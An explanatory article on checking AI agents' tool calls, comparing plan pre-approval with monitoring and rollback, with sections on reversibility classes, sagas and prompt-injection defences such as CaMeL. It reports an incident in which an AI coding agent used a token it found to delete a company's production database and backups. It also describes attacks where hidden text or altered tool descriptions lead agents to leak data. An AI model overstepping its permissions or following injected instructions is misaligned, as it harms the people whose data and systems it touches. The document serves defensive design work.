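# Approving an AI agent's tool-call plan in advance versus monitoring it and rolling back

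## The two approaches and where each puts the decision

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by looking up a record, changing a file, moving money or sending a message. People who deploy an agent usually want some check on what it does. They can have the agent write out its whole plan and judge that plan before anything happens, or they can let the agent work, log each step, and undo any step that turns out to be wrong. The choice affects how long the task takes, how much the agent must work out in advance, and which mistakes get through.

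Both approaches rely on the fact that a language model produces text and cannot itself open a database or charge a card. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* explains that the developer specifies which operations are available and what their inputs and outputs look like, the model outputs a structured request for one of them, and other code carries it out. Each such request is a tool call, and the program that receives and executes it is the runtime. The result then goes back into the conversation, where the model reads it before producing its next output. OpenAI's *Function calling* illustrates this loop with a weather lookup, in which the application returns the reading for Paris to the model along with the original question, and the model answers in a sentence. An agent repeats this loop many times. Because the model runs nothing itself, other software can always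 step in between a request and its execution.

In free chaining, the plain form of the loop, the agent picks each call after seeing the result of the previous one, with no plan fixed in advance.

In pre-approval, the agent first writes a plan, which is a proposed sequence of tool calls with any branches and conditions. An approver then accepts or refuses the whole plan before the first call runs. The approver may be a person, a second model, or a program that checks rules. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule-checking program. An airline's policy requires an agent to confirm, before cancelling a reservation, that none of its flights has been flown. The checker rejects a cancellation plan that omits this confirmation before any tool runs.

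The other approach lets the agent chain tool calls freely and adds monitoring and rollback. A monitor, which is a program or a model, reads the log of calls and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The detection delay is the number of calls, or the time, between a harmful call and the alarm. After the alarm, a rollback returns the system to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of its earlier state. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the agent's working environment after every tool call, so that a user can go back to any of those points.

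Many current products use a per-call gate instead of either approach. The gate checks a single call just before it runs and can block it. A familiar example is the permission prompt in a coding assistant, which asks the user to allow or refuse a command. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) places OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and the LangChain framework in this group.

### One refund under each arrangement

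Suppose a customer asks a shop to cancel an order and refund the money. The shop's AI support agent has five tool calls to make: read the order, read the refund policy, cancel the shipment, refund 80 dollars, and email the customer.

Under pre-approval, the agent writes down the five calls and adds a condition after the second: it will continue if the policy allows a refund for this order, and otherwise stop and pass the case to a member of staff. The approver decides before anyone has read the order or the policy. The approver can check that the steps come in a sensible order, that the policy check precedes the cancellation, and that the refund has an upper limit, but not whether this customer qualifies, because that depends on the results of the first two calls. Once the plan is approved, and if the condition is met, the agent carries out the cancellation, the refund and the email without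 asking again.

Under free chaining, the agent starts reading at once. It cancels, refunds and writes to the customer as soon as each result leads it to the next call, without waiting for approval. The monitor reads the log entries as they arrive and judges each call after it has taken effect, when it can compare the agent's actions with the order and the policy text.

Now suppose the agent overlooks a clause in the policy that excludes clearance goods, and this order was a clearance item. The cancellation is then the first harmful call. Suppose also that the monitor raises its alarm only after the fifth call.

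| Call | Effect | Calls that run between approval and this call | Calls that run between this call and the alarm | Correction after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the order | None | 0 | – | None needed |
| 2. Read the refund policy | None | 1 | – | None needed |
| 3. Cancel the shipment | The courier drops the parcel | 2 | 2 | Book a new delivery |
| 4. Refund 80 dollars | The money goes to the customer | 3 | 1 | Charge the customer again |
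| 5. Email the customer | The customer has the message | 4 | 0 | Send a second email |

Pre-approval does not necessarily prevent this mistake, because the approver accepted a correct condition and the agent then misapplied it. Only a separate check of the condition while the plan runs would stop the cancellation. If the agent had instead left the policy out and gone straight from the order to the cancellation, an approver could have noticed the missing step before anything happened, while a monitor would have noticed it only after the shipment was cancelled. Pre-approval is therefore better at catching faults in the plan's structure than faults that depend on what the calls return. Monitoring can catch both, but it catches them late.

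A per-call gate does poorly on either mistake if it receives only the current call. An agent that read the policy correctly and one that misread it send the gate the same request to refund 80 dollars, which passes any rule that permits refunds under 100. Chen and colleagues state the difficulty formally. Let *H* be the full history of a task and π(*H*) the part of it that a checking mechanism receives. If π(*H*) = π(*H′*) for an acceptable history *H* and an unacceptable history *H′*, the mechanism cannot reliably decide whether the effect should go ahead. Pre-approval has the same limit, because a customer who qualifies and one who does not can lead to the same plan.

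Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a computer outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, and posts the summary to the team's chat channel. Reading logs is necessary, summarising is routine and the team expects the message, so each call is defensible alone, but together they can leak the key. Chen and colleagues ran 45 multi-step workflows with similar risks. Checks that they modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before the harmful effect became lasting or visible, while their own system, which judges the task as a whole, stopped all 45. The size of the gap deserves some caution because they built both their own system and the checks they compared it with.

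Developers can also give a gate the record of earlier calls, as He et al. do with a gate that checks every call. Such a gate would detect a cancellation with no policy lookup before it, but it doesn't check later steps. If it blocks the refund after the agent has cancelled the shipment, the customer is left with neither parcel nor money, and the gate provides no way to fix this. He et al. point out that run-time checks in general can prevent a violation but leave the agent stuck because of steps it has already taken. A check of the whole plan can find this problem before the agent acts.

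### Commit, abort, rollback and compensation

The vocabulary for undoing an agent's work comes from databases, where programmers faced the problem decades earlier. A transaction is a group of actions that take effect together or not at all. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea to contract law, in which a deal binds all the parties or none of them. A transaction commits if it succeeds, which makes its effects permanent, and otherwise aborts, which leaves no effects. The database logs the old and new values for each change so that it can undo an aborted transaction by reversing the logged changes. A program can also declare save points during a transaction, which serve as checkpoints.

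For an agent, commit is the moment when an effect the system has held back from the real world becomes lasting or visible to others. If the system holds nothing back, each call effectively commits as it runs.

Gray saw that some actions do not fit the scheme. A log record cannot bring back notes that a cash dispenser has paid out, so the system has to defer such an action until the transaction commits. He also described a travel agency that books flights, a car and a hotel for one customer. The customer sees a single transaction, but the airline and the hotel each treat their booking as a complete transaction, which the agency cannot abort afterwards. If the customer drops the trip, the agency has to cancel the bookings with further transactions, which Gray called compensating transactions. The refund agent is in much the same position, because the shop controls its own order records but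 not the courier's schedule, the card network or the customer's inbox.

Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. In *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the theory, Colombo and Pace distinguish it from rollback, which leaves no evidence of either the action or its reversal. Compensation leaves both on record, so an account that has paid out a sum and received it back differs from one that never paid. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* therefore claims only that compensation produces a consistent state, which may not be the state that would have existed had the original transaction never run.

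Compensation is sometimes the right choice even inside one's own database. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, describe a shop that reserves an item and then has to release it. If the system restores the old stock figure, it erases any reservation another customer has made since. It has to compensate by adding one to the current figure.

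Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, turned compensation into a general method. Their concern was the long transaction, which holds on to database resources and keeps shorter ones waiting. A saga is a long transaction split into a sequence of smaller ones, each of which can commit by itself while other work goes on in between. The system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to amend the part that did. Compensations generally run in reverse order. With *T* for a step and *C* for its compensation, a saga that fails at its fourth step runs

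*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁.

In the refund task, the first two steps only read data, so they need no compensation. If the payment service refuses the refund, *C*₃ books the delivery again. The drawback is that other people can observe the intermediate states. The courier may already have sent the parcel back to the warehouse, and a refund that went through would appear on the customer's account before the task finished.

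Sagas carry over to agents, but the compensation needs a different trigger. In ordinary business software, a failed step usually starts it, such as when the card is declined or the courier has no van. An agent's harmful call often succeeds. If the agent issues an 80-dollar refund that the policy forbids, the payment service processes it without an error, so nothing triggers the compensation until a monitor or a person flags the refund. That may be too late. In the scheme that Colombo and Pace describe, the system stores a compensation as each step completes and, in the standard sequence, discards the whole set once the transaction succeeds. If the alarm came after the last call, there would be no compensations left to run unless the designer had chosen to keep them for longer.

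Writers on agents do not all define rollback the same way. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a return to a checkpoint together with compensation for whatever has already committed. Keeping the two separate is clearer, because a system may be able to return to a checkpoint but not compensate for what has already committed.

When an approval is "transactional", the approver accepts or rejects the plan as a whole and cannot accept the cancellation while refusing the refund. An approved plan can still stop halfway, because its five calls go one by one to an order database, a courier, a payment service and a mail server. None of these systems has any record of the plan, and any call can fail after earlier ones have taken effect. All-or-nothing execution requires undo logs, compensations or some way to hold effects back, whether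 or not anyone approved the plan.

### The argument for judging outcomes

For AI agents, the contrast between the two approaches goes back to *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used the terms "pre-facto" and "post-facto" validation for checking an action before and after it runs. At that time, people commonly read a model's code or proposed action before letting it run. Patil and colleagues argued that code is notoriously hard to understand and that people can often judge the output more easily once it exists, so they proposed letting the action run first.

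They accepted that many applications could not use this approach unless something limited the risk, and they offered two safeguards. The first is undo. For a database, their runtime can hold a transaction open until the user commits it, which guarantees a clean reversal but reduces performance. Or it can let the change through and undo it later with a reverse operation written by the model, which avoids making other users wait but may fail. The second safeguard, for actions that can't be undone, is what they called damage confinement, which means limiting in advance how much harm the agent can do. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to the bank account. In the refund case, a cap on the amount would serve the same purpose.

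This is an argument about design, and Patil and colleagues ran no experiment in which people judged the same tasks before and after execution. They acknowledged that their advocacy was "somewhat philosophical". They wrote that people would rather taste a cake than check its recipe, but that for an audit report it may be better to examine the process. The refund resembles both cases, because anyone can confirm that 80 dollars reached the right customer, but checking whether the customer was entitled to it requires examining how the agent applied the policy.

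There are two more reasons to be cautious about the argument. Much of it rests on code being hard to read, but a plan of five named calls with one condition is much easier to read than a script. Patil and colleagues also listed delayed feedback among the main problems of building on language models. Errors may surface only after later work depends on them, which is a particular problem for post-facto checks. As a partial remedy, they suggested that services offer a dry run, in which a person could look at the result of an action and approve it before it became final.

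## Sorting tool calls by whether they can be undone

An approver reading the refund agent's plan should look hardest at the calls that the shop could not take back, and a designer who relies on rollback needs to know where rollback will fail. Both therefore start by sorting the calls. Four classes are enough for most purposes:

- calls that change nothing, such as looking up a record
- exactly reversible calls, which have an inverse that restores the earlier state, such as setting a flag that another call can unset
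- compensable calls, which have no exact inverse but allow compensation at some cost, such as booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee
- irreversible calls, whose effect nobody can restore or adequately compensate, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses the same four classes but describes a call that changes nothing as "idempotent". That word normally means that running an operation twice has the same effect as running it once, which is also true of deleting a file.

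Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact reversibility. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the caller must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change in the meantime. They also add a fifth class, "hard to recover", for effects that only a human or an outside process can reverse. An automatic rollback has to treat these calls as irreversible.

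The refund agent's five calls sort as follows.

| Call | Class | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the order | Changes nothing | Opening the order locks it for other staff |
| 2. Read the refund policy | Changes nothing | – |
| 3. Cancel the shipment | Compensable | Exactly reversible if the shop has not yet told the courier; irreversible if it was the last item and someone else has bought it |
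| 4. Refund 80 dollars | Compensable | Irreversible if the customer's card no longer accepts a charge |
| 5. Email the customer | Irreversible | Compensable if a correction would put the matter right |

Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Each position makes sense for some emails. A second message can correct a wrong refund date, but it can't make the customer forget another customer's home address. If an email has to be classified before its contents are known, irreversible is the safer choice.

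### Why the tool's name does not settle the class

The class of a database query tool depends on its arguments, because looking up an order changes nothing while running a deletion may destroy data. The first word of the query is not enough to classify it. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a query beginning with SELECT, the command for reading, can still have effects through the functions it calls. In their own review of tool labels, an AI assistant recommended "no effect" for a browser search tool, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file.

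Whether a tool call can be undone also depends on the state of the system it changes. Waghmare and Sufi ran six real tools for Git, which tracks versions of files, and SQLite, a small database, and then tried the obvious way of undoing each change. Undoing an ordinary Git commit restored everything they measured, but when a merge was pending, the same undo lost the markers that record the merge. In SQLite, dropping a newly created table restored the database unless the table used automatic numbering, in which case the undo left an empty internal table behind. If someone else had added a row to the new table in the meantime, dropping the table erased that row too, even though the database then looked just as it had before the agent acted. They tried only two versions of each scenario, so the results show that these exceptions exist but not how common they are.

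They found the same with closing a browser tab that contains unsent text. Reopening the tab restored the text of a plain form field in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons.

### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 shows how time limits and permissions affect whether a tool call can be undone. PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. An AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups of the storage volume that held it with one call to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April.

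According to Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a `volumeDelete` request to Railway's programming interface (API). The token gave access to everything in the account. The API then deleted volumes immediately and permanently, while a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway already knew about this difference. On 13 April, a customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same API request, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*).

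On 27 April, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, announced that Railway had recovered the company's data, in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces. Abdelwahab confirms the recovery and says that the customer has all its data. The evidence that the recovery was complete comes mainly from Railway, and Tom's Hardware says only "apparently in full". Two reports of permanent loss are out of date because they relied on what Crane had said before the recovery. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, wrote that a three-month-old backup had survived and that everything since then was permanently lost. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months.

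Abdelwahab explains that the deletion spread to the customer's backups and made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure. He does not say which copy Railway used. Nobody at PocketOS could have restored the volume without Railway, so the company had to treat the call as irreversible when the agent made it. Customers can't count on the same help. In *Database Recovery*, persone950 later asked Railway to restore a deleted database and received an automated reply that the company does not recover data lost through users' own actions. The recovery also did not undo the days in which rental businesses had to work without their recent bookings.

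Railway has since made the call reversible in some cases, without changing its name. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours. An automated support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* adds that they are restored through a link emailed to the workspace's administrators. An administrator who reads the email in time can therefore undo the deletion, but an agent without access to that mailbox cannot.

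Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. This answer is not evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it after the deletion, and an explanation of a mistake can be plausible without describing the process that produced it. The evidence that the token had broad access and that the API deleted the volume immediately does not depend on the agent's answer.

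### When a harmless read leads to a leak

A call that changes nothing may still put private information into the model's context, and a later call can send that information out. When the refund agent reads the order, it receives the customer's address and perhaps part of a card number. The email it writes four calls later could include them. The access key in the previous section's outage example leaked the same way, through a harmless-looking read and a routine message.

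Waghmare and Sufi handle this with a session-wide rule. Once the agent has read data, every later call that could send data out counts as irreversible unless all its destinations are on an approved list. They tested the rule on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The attack had succeeded in 47 runs, and they could identify the call responsible in 29 of these. The session rule would have required approval before all 29 calls. A simpler rule that requires approval before any call that writes data would have caught 18, and one that requires it only before high-severity calls would have caught 9.

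All 11 extra catches came from treating web page requests as possible leaks. An agent can put private text into the web address it requests, and the server can then read that text. When Waghmare and Sufi counted these requests as ordinary reads, the session rule also caught only 18. The result is good evidence for checking web requests, but it does not show that the rule stops attacks in general.

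The session rule is crude because it treats emails the same way whether or not they contain private data. In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose a finer method for a command line that users control in plain language. Their system would trace which local files contributed to the arguments of an outside call and ask the user before sending it. The tracing relies on the model first writing a program whose data flow other software can analyse. It would be harder to apply to free chaining, where data passes through the model between calls.

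### Three ways of assigning classes

The simplest method is for the designer to label every tool in advance, as Zhai and colleagues do in their study of what happens when a user changes the request while the agent is working. Their Proposition 1 gives the cost of each completed call that conflicts with the new request. The cost is zero if the call changed nothing, and the cost of running the inverse if the call was exactly reversible. If the call was compensable, some cost is unavoidable, and if it was irreversible, the agent can no longer satisfy the new request in full. The proposition only makes explicit what the definitions of the classes already imply. It is useful because it shows that a better model cannot reduce these costs once the call has run, whereas better tools could have avoided them.

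Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio ρ, the share of a task's available tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible. For the refund task it is 2/5. They claim that a run of *n* calls will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* calls that cannot be exactly reversed, which gives three for the refund agent. That is correct here because the agent uses each of its five tools once. But the bound holds only if an agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with the same tools could read 20 orders and change nothing.

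In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 carried out three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, over 1,008 runs. The user's request changed just after the first call that was not exactly reversible. Rolling back only to the earliest conflicting call scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, while restarting from scratch scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41. The experiment supports keeping work that does not conflict with the new request, but it did not measure how often labels are wrong, because the simulated tools' labels were correct by design.

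Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that labels 536 real tools on 20 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. They label 333 tools as having no effect and 115 as irreversible, but only 31 as exactly reversible. Each tool has a base label for its broadest effect, and rules can lower the label for narrower uses, for example when the arguments limit the call to a preview. The registry treats anything it does not recognise as irreversible.

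The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 rule checks, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules, so this shows only that the code follows them. Two other comparisons say more about the labels:

- MCP lets a tool's developer mark it as read-only or destructive. Of the 481 tools for which Waghmare and Sufi could compare these marks with the registry, 118 came out in a different class. Ten tools that the registry calls irreversible had marks that implied no effect at all.
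- Sufi reviewed a sample of the labels and gave ratings for 148 tools. He agreed with the registry on 75, chose a more cautious class for 67 and a less cautious one for 6. He kept the "exactly reversible" label for just one of the 31 tools that had it.

Neither figure is a true error rate, because Sufi helped create the registry and approved most of his ratings in batches from an AI system's suggestions. Still, the exactly reversible class nearly disappeared, which is a reason to require a tested undo procedure before using that label.

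Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, work out the class just before the call runs. A person first writes down, for each tool that changes data, which action reverses it and what is lost in the process. POLAR then searches for a chain of inverse actions and gives each step a score φ between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the entry. A change that the same tool can reverse under some condition also scores *w* if the condition holds, and otherwise 0. A compensation scores *w*(1 − *loss*). Calls that use something up for good or send something outside score 0. The whole chain π gets the score of its weakest step,

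φ(π) = min φ(*u*), taken over all steps *u* in π,

and POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete chain or the score is below 0.80.

Suppose the shop's entries gave the cancellation *w* = 0.95 and the refund *w* = 0.90, each with a loss of 0.10 (all assumed figures). The two would score 0.855 and 0.81, so together they would just pass. Adding the email would reduce the score to 0. POLAR never carries out the inverse actions, so a high score shows that someone recorded them, not that they work.

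Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. POLAR blocked 1,745 decisions, 910 of them because it found no complete chain of inverses and 833 because the call had an outside effect. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the share of mistaken blocks is unknown.

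It is also unclear whether the search for inverses helps. Kang and colleagues also tested a version on the airline tasks that allowed only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version blocked nearly every change, but it still raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search. The small model in that test may have benefited simply from being unable to change much.

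### What a wrong label costs

If a system wrongly labels a call "reversible", the agent makes it without asking, and nobody learns that the label was wrong until a rollback fails, after the harm is done. Wrongly labeling a call "irreversible" makes someone spend time on an unnecessary approval.

Mislabeling a call as "reversible" is much worse than mislabeling it as "irreversible" when the possible loss is large. Suppose the agent gets a call wrong once in 100 times, an approval costs one dollar of someone's time, and the approver catches every mistake. For a deletion that would cost 5,000 dollars if wrong, a mistaken "reversible" label means an expected loss of 50 dollars per call, while a mistaken "irreversible" label costs one dollar for an unneeded approval. For the 80-dollar refund, the expected loss is 80 cents, so asking for approval costs slightly more than it saves. The cautious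 default therefore makes most sense for calls whose possible loss is large or unknown.

A label can wrongly mark a call as reversible because someone left out one of its effects. In POLAR, if someone records that one tool reverses another but forgets that the original call also notifies a supplier, the call can pass. Waghmare and Sufi's registry guards against part of this problem by starting from the broadest effect and lowering the class only for specific, recognised arguments.

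Requiring approval for changes causes frequent interruptions when an agent does little besides make changes. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary runs with no attack, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that their session rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or for about 22% of all calls. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption. The rule that requires approval only for high-severity calls would have done so 1,087 times and left 312 of the successful runs uninterrupted, but it caught only 9 of the 29 attacks. These counts come from recordings, so they do not show how people would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

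Blocking a call outright disrupts a task more than asking about it. In the shop tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers legitimately request. The average score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues consider these blocks a plausible cause of the lower scores in the shop tasks, but did not test this separately.

A system can avoid some approvals by saving a copy of the state before a call, which may make an irreversible call reversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, this removed only one approval across the 1,209 ordinary runs. Only 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for a safe copy, and 14 of those were in runs where an attacker had planted instructions.

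## Writing a plan that can be judged before the first call

An approver who knows which calls are hard to undo can focus on them. Under pre-approval, the agent must list those calls before it has read anything, so the value of the approval depends on how much the agent can express in the plan at that point.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, a design guide by Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), divides the work between two components. A planner, usually a capable model, writes the whole plan, and an executor, which can be a smaller model or ordinary code, carries it out one step at a time. An optional verifier, which can be a person or a program, does the approver's job by inspecting the plan before the executor starts. The plan may be a numbered list in plain language, a structured file that software can read, or a graph of which steps depend on which. For the refund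 task, a graph would show that reading the order and reading the policy are independent, so the executor could do both at once.

### Four versions of the refund plan

The simplest plan is a flat list with every value filled in:

1. Read order 4417.
2. Read the refund policy.
3. Cancel the shipment.
4. Refund 80 dollars.
5. Email the customer to confirm the refund of 80 dollars.

The agent has not read the order yet, so it must have taken the 80 dollars from the customer's message. If the customer misremembered the price, the shop refunds the wrong amount. Reading the policy also serves no purpose, because the agent cancels the shipment whatever the policy contains.

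A placeholder solves the first problem. It stands for a value that an earlier call will supply, so the fourth step becomes "refund the total shown in the order". This works only if the planner knows in advance that an order record has a total and what that field is called. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran into this difficulty when testing CaMeL, a system in which a model writes the whole plan as a program before any tool runs. CaMeL's planner never sees the results its code will handle, so it can't work out their structure by looking at them, as an ordinary agent can. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the returned data to every tool before they got reasonable performance.

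Branches cover facts that change what the agent should do, such as a parcel that has already shipped. A bounded loop repeats a step up to a stated number of times, which helps when an order contains several items. With all three additions, the plan looks like this:

```
order  = read_order(4417)
policy = read_refund_policy()

if order has more than 10 items: stop, pass to staff
for each item in order:
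    if policy excludes item: stop, pass to staff

if order.total > 100 dollars: stop, pass to staff

if order.status is "shipped":
    email(order.email, return instructions)
else:
    cancel_shipment(order.shipment)
    refund(order.total, order.card)
    email(order.email, confirmation of order.total)
```

The check on the total comes before the cancellation, so that a large order can't stop the plan halfway.

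| Version | What the approver can judge | What the approver cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | The order of the calls and the stated amount | Whether the amount matches the order |
| With placeholders | Where each value will come from and any limit on it | The value itself |
| With branches | The response to each situation the planner foresaw | Which branch will run, and what happens in a situation nobody foresaw |
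| With a bounded loop | The largest number of repetitions | The actual number |

The approver should check what each loop contains. The loop above only compares items with the policy, so ten repetitions do no harm. If it issued a refund of up to 100 dollars for each item, the plan would authorise up to 1,000 dollars and would also need a limit on the total.

Branches make a plan take longer to read. A plan with *k* yes-or-no conditions can have up to 2^*k* paths, or 1,024 for ten conditions. The refund plan stays short because, for most of its conditions, one branch ends the plan. Branches also don't prevent the clearance-goods mistake described earlier, because the agent can still misapply a correct condition.

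### When the plan depends on results

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against hidden instructions, sorts users' requests by how much they leave to outside content. A request to change an address to one the user has typed out is fully specified, so a flat list of calls is enough. A request to pay the bill in a certain file leaves the amount and the payee open, which placeholders can handle. A request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address leaves the actions themselves open. The planner cannot write the calls before reading the list, and any branches it adds would be guesses about its contents.

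One remedy is to let the shop's agent make the two read calls without approval before it plans. The agent can then submit a plan with the real amount and the relevant policy clause, and the approver can check whether this customer qualifies. But the agent will have read text written by other people, and instructions hidden in that text can influence the plan. The facts may also change while the plan awaits approval, for instance if the courier collects the parcel.

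Conditional plans like the one above need only one approval, but they grow quickly when the agent's environment is unpredictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. On AgentDojo, whose tools return structured data, CaMeL's plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches in about 52 lines of code. The computer-use plans averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches in 213 lines. Roughly half the steps were fallbacks that did not run in any given run of the plan, but a careful approver would have to read them all.

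With approval in stages, the approver accepts the first part of a plan, sees the results and then judges the next part. The approver can't judge the whole task before it starts, and a refusal can leave it half done, as with a per-call gate. It is safer to end a stage just before the first call that is hard to undo, and to keep calls that depend on each other in the same stage.

The last remedy is replanning, in which the agent abandons the rest of a plan when a result contradicts it and submits a new one. Replanning needs the least foresight, but nobody knows in advance how many approvals the task will take, and the planner has to learn something about the result that broke the plan. Even the fact that a plan failed can reveal information. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss the criticism that CaMeL's repeated attempts can leak private data, because whether a check passes can depend on that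 data.

A simple formula gives the number of approvals under replanning. Suppose a task takes *n* calls and each call invalidates the rest of the plan with probability *v*. The agent needs one approval at the start and, on average, *nv* more, so the expected count is

1 + *nv*.

For a task of 20 calls, this gives 2 approvals at *v* = 0.05 and 7 at *v* = 0.3 (both probabilities are assumed). These figures hold if the calls are independent and equally likely to invalidate the plan, and if a new plan does not change the total number of calls. Under the same assumptions, the chance of finishing with the original plan is (1 − *v*)^*n*, or about 36% at *v* = 0.05 and less than 0.1% at *v* = 0.3.

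Real surprises probably cluster, because an agent that has misunderstood a system is likely to be wrong about several calls in a row. Clustering does not change the expected count if *v* is the average probability, but it makes the count vary more between tasks. Seven approvals are still far fewer than the 20 needed to approve every call separately, but each one covers a whole plan, and at *v* = 0.3 only about three calls run before the next plan arrives.

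### The security argument for planning first

Writing the plan early also protects against prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that AgentDojo tests. If an agent chooses each call as it goes, a hidden instruction can lead it to forward the user's files. If the plan is fixed in advance, the agent doesn't choose its next call, so the instruction can't add one.

Del Rosario and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, a term from software security for keeping a program to its intended paths. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition for agents, a program written in advance from trusted information determines which tool calls run, given the values that earlier calls return. Hidden text can therefore change values, and so affect which branch runs, but it cannot add a call or create an order of calls that is not in the plan.

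The argument holds only if the planner reads nothing an attacker controls. A personal assistant can reasonably trust its user's request. But the refund agent gets its request from a customer who may be lying, so the shop would have to plan from its own instructions and treat the customer's message as untrusted data.

Tool descriptions are a weaker point because the planner reads them before any tool runs. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an account-backup tool whose altered description includes an instruction to email account details to an attacker. The planner adds the email step even though it never calls the backup tool. Shi and colleagues altered the descriptions of about 40% of the tools in AgentDojo and tested the attack against five defences, with GPT-4o as the planner. The attack still succeeded relatively often. CaMeL was not one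 of the five, but its planner also relies on tool descriptions, so writing the plan early would not by itself stop this attack.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It handles a request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions and writes a Python program containing every tool call, branch and loop.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each result in a variable. The planning model never sees these results.
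3. Where the task requires understanding free text, such as finding the amount in an invoice, the program passes the text to a second model. This "quarantined" model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this record against a policy before each tool call.

The last step covers attacks that don't change the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of hidden text that changes a recipient's address or a file name, which the policy check can block. It also describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, but later tests have been less favourable.

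In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL's released code stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw*'s own defence, which keeps the step-by-step loop, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. The exact gap may not carry over to other set-ups, because the developers of the competing system ran the comparison and had to connect CaMeL through an adapter.

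The policy checks account for some of the failed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, with the checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with each of the two models tested, because the rules made many tasks impossible. One suggested remedy, letting the user confirm a data flow that the policy would otherwise block, helps but brings back approval in the middle of the run.

Planning in advance can lower an agent's success rate even without these checks. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original authors, switched the checks off and tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any results. Often a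 result showed that another call was needed, but the program had no branch for it.

The same researchers tested attacks on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrating agent passes work to others, with 949 attacks per model. The average success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% when every agent used it separately. The remaining attacks worked because one agent copied text from a tool result into its instructions to another, which then planned from that text as if the user had written it. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent such text through a separate channel that no planner reads, no attack succeeded. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, though it might not resist attacks designed specifically against it.

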